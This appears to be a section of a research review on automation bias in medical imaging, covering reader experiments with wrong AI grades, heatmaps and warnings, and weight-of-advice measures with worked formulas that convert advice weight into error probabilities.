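
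Accuracy on the mammograms with unaltered grades rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with grades and heatmaps. This suggests that readers still relied on the AI to some extent, but it compares the first round with the last, so practice could also have contributed. Comparing the second and third rounds would be more useful. Readers should follow fewer wrong grades but just as many right ones in the third round if heatmaps help them recognise errors, whereas they should follow fewer of both if heatmaps or experience merely make them sceptical.

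The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks because there were only six readers. After adjustment, Pesapane and colleagues estimate that in AI-first reading the odds of following a wrong grade with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them (95% interval 0.44 to 0.71). The odds ratio from the raw counts is 0.38, a larger effect. Adjustment can account for differences between readers, but it can't remove the effect of the order of the rounds if everyone had the same order.

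### Explanations that make a wrong answer persuasive

A chest X-ray experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues suggests that explanations may not protect readers from incorrect AI advice. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight cases with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong for two of the eight cases, which varied at random between physicians. For one group, the AI drew a box around the region that supposedly supported its diagnosis. For the other, it showed a typical X-ray of the disease it had diagnosed, for comparison.

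| | Highlighted region | Similar example image |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians were more accurate with a box highlighting the abnormality than with an example image. The difference was largest for a rib fracture (64% versus 46%) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% versus 80%). A box shows a physician where to look, which helps most if the abnormality is easy to overlook.

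When the advice was wrong, physicians made the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time with either explanation. They did 2.5 percentage points worse with boxes, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better. Physicians did worse with boxes on four of the eight X-rays and better on the other four.

Physicians spent about four seconds less considering the advice when it came with a box. On a measure that combined speed with agreement, boxes led them to agree with the AI more quickly, even when it was wrong. With either explanation, they spent less than a second longer on incorrect advice than on correct advice, so most of them probably didn't notice the errors.

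Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two explanations but didn't test advice without one, so both might have helped or harmed by the same amount. Their results don't directly contradict the benefit that Pesapane and colleagues found, but an error rate of 75% makes it hard to believe that either explanation gave much protection.

Gaube and colleagues' earlier experiment offers a rough comparison, because Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues took their cases and advice from it. In that experiment, which gave the advice as text, radiologists accepted the wrong diagnosis about 50% of the time and other readers 62%, both well below the 75% in the newer experiment. The comparison gives no sign that boxes or example images helped people resist bad advice. It also doesn't show that explanations increased the harm, because three-quarters of the physicians in the newer experiment were residents and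 its scoring gave no credit for replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared advice with and without marks on the X-ray. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether marks protect people from wrong advice or make it more convincing.

### Why the experiments might disagree

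Heatmaps appeared to help in one experiment, while neither type of explanation seemed to help in the other. The simplest reason for this difference is the order of the rounds. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues assigned explanations to physicians at random, so practice can't account for differences between their groups. Each physician also saw only two wrong diagnoses and so had little chance to learn that the AI was unreliable.

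The source of the explanations may also matter. In the chest X-ray experiment, three radiologists created explanations to fit each diagnosis, including the wrong ones, so a physician who received a false diagnosis of pneumonia also saw a plausible location for it. In the mammography experiment, the heatmaps came from a standard technique called Grad-CAM, and the researchers shifted the AI's grades separately. If the heatmaps still reflected the program's original analysis, some may have clashed with the grades beside them and alerted readers to the error. When a program makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap is likely to fit that mistake.

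Neither experiment can test this idea, because neither varied how well the explanation matched the wrong answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) examined mismatches between medical AI advice and its explanation. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was accurate, the explanation misled people into agreeing with the advice, apparently because they gave the AI credit for getting the details right. An accurate heatmap beside a shifted grade could therefore make the grade more convincing instead of helping readers notice the error.

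A heatmap also might not reveal an error of one category, because it shows where the program found something important but not why it chose grade 4 over grade 3. Radiologists described a similar limit in interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions but not how the AI used those lesions to determine the cancer's stage. They most trusted an explanation that resembled their own clinical reasoning, but that resemblance might also make a mistaken conclusion easier to accept.

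Heatmaps might also reduce reliance by pointing to the wrong place, which could make readers doubt the program's grades in general, including the correct ones. When researchers tested Grad-CAM heatmaps on another mammography program, the hottest point fell within the marked cancer for only 41% of women with cancer. The figure was no higher among cancers the program had correctly detected. Researchers could test this explanation with Pesapane and colleagues' data, because the readers in that study saw correct grades both with and without heatmaps.

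The difference in experience between the two groups is a less likely explanation. Heatmaps appeared to help the least experienced mammogram readers most, cutting their AI-first rate from 41.7% to 20.0%. If explanations generally help inexperienced readers, an experiment with mostly residents should have been likely to show a benefit. Instead, those physicians accepted wrong advice more often than the mammogram readers did without heatmaps, though a wrong diagnosis and a shifted grade are too different to compare closely.

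### Telling people that the software makes mistakes

In 2023, researchers at the University of Warwick reported three experiments on whether warnings make people less reliant on CAD. For each experiment, they recruited 40 people with no training in reading mammograms from a university participant pool, with average ages between 18 and 24. They gave participants a short lesson in recognising the four cancers they had digitally added to healthy mammograms. CAD placed a red box around the cancer in 60% of the images that contained one, put the box in the wrong place in 20% and left the other 20% unmarked. It also placed a box on a quarter of the images without cancer.

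In the first experiment, half the participants read that CAD greatly helps people find cancer. The others read that it was likely to make them miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. The two groups did not differ noticeably in misses or false alarms, and both made more of these errors when the boxes were wrong.

The second experiment used a much stronger warning, which said that CAD was often incorrect and ended with "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The comparison group read that CAD was accurate and that they should use it. With wrong boxes, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, though the evidence for both differences was weak (p = 0.04 and 0.03). With correct boxes, the two groups missed about the same share of cancers, so the warned group was probably still using the boxes.

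The third experiment repeated the strong warning, but only 10% of its images contained cancers, compared with half in the first two experiments. The warning again reduced false alarms from wrong boxes but made no clear difference to missed cancers. In ordinary breast screening, far fewer than 10% of images contain cancers. If warnings prevent fewer misses as cancers become rarer, they may do little to prevent misses in screening, where those errors matter most.

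Even when the strong warning worked, the experiments may have overstated its effect because they had no group with neutral instructions. Part of the difference could have come from telling the other participants to trust CAD. A hospital also wouldn't want to give its radiologists this warning, since software is of no use if they ignore it. A realistic warning would describe when the software tends to fail, but none of the three experiments tested one.

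The warnings also made no clear difference to how well readers detected cancers that CAD had left unmarked. This is a serious limitation because reading with CAD seemed to do the most harm for unmarked cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up experiment. A reader who has heard that the software's boxes are unreliable may question a misplaced box but still be reassured when there is no box.

Radiologists might respond to warnings differently from these participants, who averaged less than two seconds per image in the second experiment. Radiologists take far longer and could use a warning to decide where to look again. But a written warning might not outweigh months of seeing a program perform well in their own work.

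### Does experience protect readers?

In most experiments that compared experience levels, wrong suggestions affected the least experienced readers the most. The measures in the table differ, so only the two groups within each row can be compared with each other.

| Experiment | Measure under wrong suggestions | Least experienced | Most experienced | Size of most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
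| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong grades | 80% | 55% | 5 |
| Pesapane and colleagues, AI-first | Followed the wrong grade | 42% | 30% | 2 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Wrong decisions about care | 55% | 11% | 10 |
| Kim and colleagues | "Certainly absent" ratings lost, out of 30 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Correct answers lost (d) | 16% | 6% | 40 |

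Part of this difference would exist even if experience gave no protection from the suggestions, because experienced readers make fewer mistakes on their own and so will usually have a lower c. Suppose a novice errs on 40% of a set of cases without AI and an expert on 20%, and each loses 30% of their correct answers after seeing wrong output. Since c = N + d(1 − N), the novice will then err on 58% of the cases and the expert on 44%. The expert looks much less susceptible, although both have the same dependence coefficient, d.

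The data from the first three experiments in the table are not enough to separate the two effects. In the first and third, nobody read the cases without suggestions. Pesapane and colleagues' readers did, but their published unaided accuracy covers only the mammograms with unaltered grades and combines all three levels of experience. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence that experience protects readers from the suggestion itself, because their residents and neuroradiologists gave almost identical ratings without AI.

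Not all results suggest that experience protects readers from wrong suggestions. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, years of practice did not significantly predict which physicians accepted wrong diagnoses. Povyakalo and colleagues found signs that computer-aided detection had hindered the most skilled readers, but skilled readers are not necessarily the most experienced, and wrong output may not have caused the harm. Experienced readers may also gain less from a good program, as confident experts did in Tschandl and Rinner's study.

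"Experienced" also means different things in different experiments. The most experienced group in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study were residents who had not finished their training. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced group had worked for an average of 2.8 years, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, but had only five months' experience with mammograms. The same doctor could therefore be classed differently in the two experiments, so we can't use these results to estimate a general reduction in c for each year of work.

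Few participants were as experienced as a hospital would expect its senior reviewers to be. The most experienced groups had five and two members in the two mammography experiments and three in the aneurysm experiment, ten people in total.

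## What is weight of advice, and what values have been measured?

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of having cancer at 40%, sees a program's estimate of 80% and settles on 52%. The doctor has moved 12 points out of a possible 40, or 30% of the way to the program's answer. Psychologists call this fraction the weight of advice, w:

w = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate) = (52 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.3.

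Weight of advice (w) is the weight a person's final estimate gives to the advice, with the rest going to their first estimate. If w is 0.3, the final estimate is 30% of the advice plus 70% of the first estimate. Someone who ignores the advice has a w of 0, and someone who adopts it completely has a w of 1. Because w measures how far an estimate moves toward the advice, it can register an influence too small to change a diagnosis.

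Researchers measure w in judge-advisor experiments. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They first typed in their best estimates. In a second phase, a computer showed each question again with the student's own first estimate and another student's, and asked for a final answer. The computer picked the advice at random from 50 real answers and never revealed the correct dates. Students earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

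The formula also works when the advice is lower than the first estimate. If a student's first answer is 1905, the advice is 1830 and the final answer is 1880, the student has moved 25 of the 75 years, and w is 0.33.

### When w is undefined or falls outside 0 to 1

If the first estimate and the advice are identical, the formula divides by zero and w is undefined. Researchers usually drop these cases, although the agreement may have made the person more confident.

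A person who moves away from the advice has a negative w, and one who moves past it has a w above 1. These values can be extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who starts at 79, sees advice of 80 and ends at 82 has a w of 3. Values below 0 or above 1 are uncommon. In Yaniv's first experiment, more than 95% of the final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice.

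Many researchers replace negative values of w with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This can make advice seem more influential than it was. Suppose two people each estimate 40, see advice of 80 and ignore it. For unrelated reasons, one then changes the estimate to 50 and the other to 30. Their values of w are 0.25 and −0.25, which average zero. Replacing −0.25 with 0 raises the average to 0.125.

### How far people usually move

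Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average w of 0.39 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.42). The advisor's apparent quality was the best predictor of w. People moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who seemed good. The advisor's actual accuracy did not independently predict w, although the team could code it for only about a third of the results.

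The true average may be somewhat lower than 0.39, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low values were never published. The narrow interval also describes only the average. The variation Bailey and colleagues report between and within studies implies a standard deviation of about 0.16, so one experiment could find an average w of 0.1 and another 0.7. The type of question explains some of this variation. When people knew nothing special about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of share prices.

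Most of these averages are below 0.5, which researchers often treat as the best weight for advice from an equally good advisor. Averaging two people's estimates helps because their errors partly cancel out. If the person and the advisor are unbiased, equally accurate and make unrelated errors, giving the advice a weight of w multiplies the variance of the person's error by w² + (1 − w)². The variance falls most at w = 0.5, by 50%, but it still falls by 42% at w = 0.3, so a person who moves only 30% of the way towards the advice gets most of the benefit.

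Yaniv found the same thing. The students gave the advice an average weight (w) of 0.27, while the best weights, calculated from the correct dates, averaged 0.44. The advice still reduced their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to w on every question would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yaniv argues that the weights were low because people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not behind the advisor's. Students with more accurate first estimates gave the advice less weight (0.20) than the others did (0.33), perhaps because they could think of more evidence for their own answers.

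### Why this does not contradict the reader studies

People give advice too little weight on average, but wrong suggestions can still mislead them, as they misled doctors in the reader studies. The average covers both good and bad advice, while the reader studies measure responses to wrong suggestions separately, and those usually deserve no weight. A person can lose accuracy both by neglecting good advice on most cases and by following bad advice on the rest.

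People could avoid this only by telling good advice from bad, and another of Yaniv's experiments suggests that they do this poorly. A computer generated advice for 76 people by adding years to their first estimates or subtracting years from them, so that half the advice pointed towards the correct date and half pointed away from it. The average w was about 0.34 for helpful advice and 0.28 for unhelpful advice, so even unhelpful advice moved people more than a quarter of the way towards it. Their overall accuracy barely changed.

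Professional radiologists can also underuse AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, an error known as correlation neglect. Access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

Judge-advisor experiments ask people for their own estimate before showing them advice, and this order may also keep w low. The veterinary radiologists who read in this order in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment revised very few of their answers. But people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into the first estimate and give it up more readily.

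### Advice that is close and advice that is far away

Yaniv also varied the distance between the advice and the first estimate. The table gives w from the experiment with 76 people, grouped by how accurate their first estimates were. The last two rows show roughly how many years people moved their estimates, calculated as w times the average distance.

| | Advice 15–20 years away | Advice 40–45 years away | Advice 70–75 years away |
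|---|---|---|---|
| w, more accurate people | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| w, less accurate people | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Shift, more accurate people | 5 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| Shift, less accurate people | 7 years | 15 years | 22 years |

More distant advice received a smaller weight but still moved people further. A lower weight for an AI's largest errors would therefore not mean that those errors distort the final estimate less.

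The pattern was less regular in an experiment that used other people's real estimates as advice. For people with accurate first estimates, w fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. For the others, w stayed between 0.44 and 0.53, possibly because they knew so little about the dates that even a very different answer seemed plausible.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argue that three distance categories are too few to show the full pattern. In six experiments that treated distance as continuous, they found that w was low for both very near and very distant advice. When the advice was near, people often kept their first estimate, presumably because the difference seemed too small to matter. The number of units people moved their estimates kept rising with distance, as in Yaniv's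 experiment.

Near advice still made people more confident in their answers, so a w of zero doesn't always mean that someone ignored the advice.

### Declining, adopting or compromising

An average w of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that an average can hide such a mixture.

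Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a model that separates these responses. In the first stage, a person declines the advice (w = 0), adopts it (w = 1) or decides to compromise. In the second stage, which applies only to people who compromise, the person chooses a value between 0 and 1. The average is then

average w = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average w among those who compromise.

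If 40% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 50% move 40% of the way towards it, the average weight of advice is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, although nobody moved exactly 30% of the way. This mix of responses matters when converting w into a probability of error, because a small shift may leave a decision unchanged, while adopting a wrong answer usually changes it.

Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three sets of data, including the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, and found that the distribution of w in each had peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. In the data from Schultze and colleagues, w was low for advice close to people's own estimates because many people declined it. In general, people favoured their own view mainly because those who compromised stayed closer to their own estimate than to the advice.

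*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model in a much larger analysis of over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. It found that compromise was the most common response overall and that people fairly rarely adopted advice completely. But the proportions varied widely between people and between studies, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. An analyst would therefore need proportions from a similar task and similar people, because the overall ones could be badly wrong for a particular group of reviewers.

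### Experts and advice from algorithms

People may give the same number more weight if they think it came from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. The average w was 0.45 among those told that an algorithm had calculated the number and 0.30 among those told that it was the average of other people's estimates. According to Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis, the label affected whether people declined or adopted the advice, but not how far they moved when they compromised.

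Even 0.45 can be too low when the advice is much better than the person's own estimate. If the two sets of errors are unrelated and unbiased, the best weight is the variance of the person's error divided by the sum of both variances. If the advice's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is then 0.8. In another experiment, with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues told some that the advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that it came from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates. The average weights were 0.24 and 0.34 respectively, although advice that combines so many estimates should get a weight close to 1.

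Logg and colleagues found that professionals took less advice than the public. They compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals' average w was below 0.3 whether they thought the advice came from people or from an algorithm. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with advice from people, but the public's were more accurate with advice from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this difference to the professionals' reluctance to use the algorithm's advice.

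The evidence for that loss of accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the reluctance. Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice scored 0.08, 0.42 and 1.55 on the three events, an average of 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 someone would get by answering 50% every time. The forecast that scored 1.55 gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and this happened on 29 December. That forecast may have been sensible but unlucky, and with only three events, luck could easily determine which group looked more accurate.

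In some experiments, people have given more weight to advice from more recent AI systems. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that people making forecasts with advice from a single source gave that advice a weight of 0.65 if it came from an AI provided by a company, and 0.55 if it came from a personal AI or a human expert. The intervals for the company AI (0.42 to 0.79) and the personal AI (0.36 to 0.70) overlap heavily, so the experiment gives little evidence that people treated them differently. People who saw advice from both AIs at once gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35.

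These weights aren't directly comparable with the 0.39 in the meta-analysis. They come from fitting one line to all the answers, which gives more influence to answers that started far from the advice. Suppose a person moves 1 unit towards advice that is 10 away and 60 units towards advice that is 100 away. The two values of w are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35, but the fitted weight is about 0.6.

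### Values measured in clinicians

Three studies have measured w in clinicians who saw numerical estimates they believed came from an AI. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) studied physicians in Vienna who estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their records. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studied nine sonographers and a junior doctor who judged fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) studied healthcare providers, mostly nurses, who estimated patients' chances of a heart attack.

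| Study | Clinicians | w without explanations | w with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laxar and colleagues (medians) | 32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Nicolson and colleagues (means) | 10 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Panigutti and colleagues (medians) | 28 | Below 0.31 | 0.31 |

The Vienna physicians' overall median of 0.33 is close to the usual laboratory figure. They didn't change their estimate in 30% of cases, and the median w in the rest was 0.5, so many of them seem to have either kept their estimate or moved it halfway toward the advice. Board-certified physicians had a lower median than residents (0.25 versus 0.37), but this difference could be due to chance.

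Explanations made no clear difference in Vienna, but the ones that the physicians saw listed a mixture of real and fictional factors, with values that the researchers had generated at random. The physicians rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. Those who said that it had influenced them more tended to have a higher w (a correlation of 0.81), so asking reviewers how much a system influenced them may be more useful than asking whether they trust it.

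The much higher weights in the ultrasound study probably reflect an unfamiliar task. Sonographers normally work out the age of a fetus from measurements, but here they judged it by eye. Their average error was 23.5 days, compared with 9.4 for the AI, and fell to 15.7 days when they had the AI's estimates. If the errors were unbiased and unrelated, the formula for the best weight gives about 0.86, so a w of 0.65 was still too low on average.

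The ten clinicians differed widely around that average. Nicolson and colleagues report that two of them agreed with the AI on every image, while another agreed on only 29% before seeing explanations. The two who always agreed would catch none of the AI's errors, and a hospital could not tell this from the average w of 0.65 alone.

Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom the AI had correctly predicted a heart attack, so its advice was always 100% and their study can't show how the clinicians would have responded to a wrong prediction. The averages from the other two studies combine better and worse advice, so none of the values in the table measures w for wrong advice alone. Panigutti and colleagues' formula also ignores the direction of a change. A nurse who moved from 60% to 50%, away from the advice, would have a w of 0.25 instead of −0.25.

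When clinicians choose between diagnoses, researchers count how often they switch, because there is no numerical distance to measure. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79.2% of the 499 cases where it differed from their own. Professors accepted it less often (65.8%) than senior residents (84.0%). Of the accepted diagnoses, 95.9% were correct. The clinicians also abandoned 46 correct diagnoses of their own, but the AI had agreed with 33 of them. Both w and switching rates can therefore include changes that contrary advice did not cause.

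Some studies of numerical decisions also count changes without measuring their size. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed the dose of a treatment in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. That figure would be the same whether they made small adjustments or copied the suggested dose.

### How radiologists interpret a program's output

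To give advice the right weight, a doctor needs to know how much it should change the probability of disease. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested whether radiologists know this, without showing them any images. The researchers told 28 radiologists how common cancer was in a group of women, how often a CAD program detected cancers, how often it raised false alarms and whether it had flagged a particular mammogram. The radiologists then estimated the chance that the woman had cancer.

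If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the program flags 95% of cancers and 5% of healthy women, it will correctly flag about 5 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about 50, so a flagged woman has about a 9% chance of cancer. Across all conditions, the radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. Even when the program detected every cancer and had cleared the mammogram, so the chance of cancer was zero, they gave estimates above zero.

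This result doesn't give a value of w, because the radiologists made no estimate before seeing the program's output. It is also weak evidence of a specific tendency to overestimate, because the correct answer was under 20% in all but a few conditions and never exceeded about 51%. People who were confused and answered near the middle of the scale would also be much too high on average.

The experiment suggests that radiologists can misinterpret a program's output even when they know its error rates. But it provides little evidence about how they use the output when they can see the image. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiments, the absence of a mark seemed to reassure readers too much, whereas in this one radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer even when the program had found nothing.

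### The anchoring index

Researchers can't calculate weight of advice (w) when readers see the AI suggestion first, because those readers don't record an estimate beforehand. Researchers can instead show different suggestions to different people and compare their answers. Jacowitz and Kahneman developed a method for doing this with anchors in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995).

First, a calibration group estimates a quantity without seeing an anchor. The researchers then choose a low anchor at the 15th percentile of these estimates and a high one at the 85th. Other people say whether the true value is above or below one of the anchors and then give their own estimate. The anchoring index is

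(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *What have I just done?* gives the example of people guessing the length of the Mississippi River after comparing it with either 70 or 2,000 miles. If the median guesses had been 500 and 1,465 miles, the index would have been 965/1,930, or 0.5.

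If everyone would have guessed x without an anchor and moves a share w of the way towards the anchor they see, the index equals w. The high-anchor group guesses x + w(high − x) and the low-anchor group guesses x + w(low − x). These guesses differ by w(high − low), and dividing by the distance between the anchors, high − low, leaves w.

To use the method for AI-first reading, researchers could show half their radiologists a mammogram with an AI score of 80% and the other half the same mammogram with a score of 20%. If the two groups' median estimates of the chance of cancer were 59% and 35%, the index would be (59 − 35)/(80 − 20), or 0.4.

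The index describes groups, so it can't show whether a particular radiologist declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. It also can't separate bias from a sensible response to useful advice, since radiologists have good reason to give some weight to an accurate program's score. But random changes of mind tend to cancel out between the groups, whereas in w they can look like influence if negative values are replaced with zero. Measuring w and the index on the same cases would help show whether answering first makes radiologists less susceptible to an AI's estimate.

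## How can a weight of advice be turned into a probability of error?

Weight of advice (w) measures how far an estimate moves, but whether the doctor makes an error depends on which side of a cut-off the final estimate falls. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of cancer at 40%, sees a program's estimate of 5% and moves 30% of the way towards it, to 29.5%. The patient still has a biopsy if the doctor's cut-off for ordering one is 20%, but not if it is 30%. In both cases w is 0.3, so a safety analyst can't work out the conditional error probability, c, from w alone.

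The cut-off depends on how bad the doctor considers each kind of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues model a radiologist as attaching one cost to a false alarm and another to a miss. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the radiologist should act when the probability of disease exceeds

cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Someone who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore act above 20%.

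To calculate c from w, we also need to know how suspicious the reader would have been alone, how much that suspicion varies, and what the AI displayed. The calculations below use invented values for all three, so they illustrate how c depends on w but don't estimate c for any real group of doctors.

### A reader who averages

Let x be a reader's private suspicion about a diseased case. Across many readings, x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The AI wrongly suggests that the patient is healthy, which corresponds to a lower value, a, on the same scale. The reader blends the two and misses the disease if the result falls below a threshold, t:

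(1 − w)x + wa < t.

Subtracting wa from both sides and dividing by 1 − w gives

x < (t − wa)/(1 − w).

The probability of this is

c = Φ(((t − wa)/(1 − w) − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. (For a false-positive suggestion, the reader errs when the blend lands above t, so the same steps apply with the inequality reversed.)

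If t = 0 and μ = σ = 1, the average diseased case lies one standard deviation above the threshold. Working alone, the reader misses Φ(−1), or 16%, of diseased cases, which is the unaided error rate, N. If a = −1 and w = 0.39, the average weight in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, the reader misses every diseased case in which x is below 0.39/0.61, or 0.64, so c is Φ(−0.36), or 36%.

The table shows c for other weights and other advice. Its last column is for a reader who never compromises.

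| w | Averaging, a = −0.2 | Averaging, a = −1 | Averaging, a = −3 | Adopting or declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

With w fixed at 0.39, c ranges from 0.19 to 0.82 depending on how strongly the AI suggests that the patient is healthy. If the advice is exactly on the threshold, c equals N whatever the weight. For an averaging reader, a program that misses a cancer therefore does little harm if its score is just below the cut-off, but a lot if its score is far below it.

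The 0.82 assumes that people give extreme advice the same weight as mild advice. With the weight of 0.17 that Yaniv's more accurate participants gave to distant advice, c at a = −3 would be only 0.35.

### A reader who adopts or declines

Now suppose the reader never compromises. With probability w, the reader takes over the AI's answer and is wrong. Otherwise the reader ignores it and errs as often as before, so

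c = (1 − w)N + w = N + w(1 − N).

With N = 0.16 and w = 0.39, c is 0.49. The averaging reader had the same average weight, but a c of 0.36 at a = −1. Now c no longer depends on how strongly the AI suggests the wrong answer, as long as the suggestion is on the wrong side of the threshold.

Rearranging the formula gives w = (c − N)/(1 − N), which is the definition of the dependence coefficient, d. For this reader, the average weight of advice equals the share of correct decisions lost, but only if the reader adopts wrong advice as often when the private answer is right as when it is wrong. The two are not equal for readers who average the advice with their own answer. For them, a w of 0.39 gives a d of 0.04 when the advice is −0.2, 0.24 when it is −1, and 0.79 when it is −3.

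In practice, people sometimes choose one of the two estimates and sometimes combine them. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that in earlier experiments by Soll and Larrick, people picked one estimate in close to half of cases and took the simple average in about a fifth. In the rest, they apparently used some other weighting. In the mixture that illustrated Himmelstein and Budescu's model, 40% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 50% move 40% of the way towards it, so the average w is 0.3. At a = −1, c is 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.35. If everyone averaged with a weight of 0.3, c would be 0.28, and if 30% adopted the advice and the rest declined it, c would be 0.41.

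Which kind of reader makes more errors depends on how extreme the advice is, so an analyst can't treat either as the worst case. At a = −1 the adopt-or-decline reader makes more errors, but at a = −3 the averaging reader does, because extreme advice pulls nearly all of that reader's blended estimates below the threshold.

For yes-or-no answers, the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer can replace w in the adopt-or-decline formula. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this rate the "switch fraction". The rate has to come from cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong.

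### Harder cases

The values so far assume that the AI's mistakes fall on cases of ordinary difficulty. But cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for the reader too, so the reader's private suspicion also tends to be low when the AI is wrong, which lowers μ. The next table varies only μ, with a = −1 and w = 0.39 as before.

| μ | N | c, averaging | c, adopting or declining |
|---|---|---|---|
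| 2 (easy) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0 (hard) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

If the AI's misses were at μ = 0, an analyst who used the μ of ordinary cases would predict a c of 0.36 for an averaging reader instead of 0.74. Mistaking one kind of reader for the other matters much less on hard cases.

On easy cases (μ = 2), wrong advice adds 7 percentage points of error for a reader who averages, because a strong private suspicion survives the averaging, but 38 points for a reader who either adopts the advice or declines it. This difference offers a way to tell the two kinds of reader apart. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' mammography experiment, radiologists often reversed a grade of 3 but rarely a grade of 4 or 5, which looks more like averaging. This isn't conclusive, since readers who adopt or decline may also decline more often when they feel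 sure.

### When the weight is different for wrong advice

Both formulas need the weight people give to wrong advice, but published averages usually combine right and wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions from ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and fake video detection. When the AI contradicted them, people who were wrong switched to its correct answer 34% of the time, and people who were right switched to its wrong answer 20% of the time.

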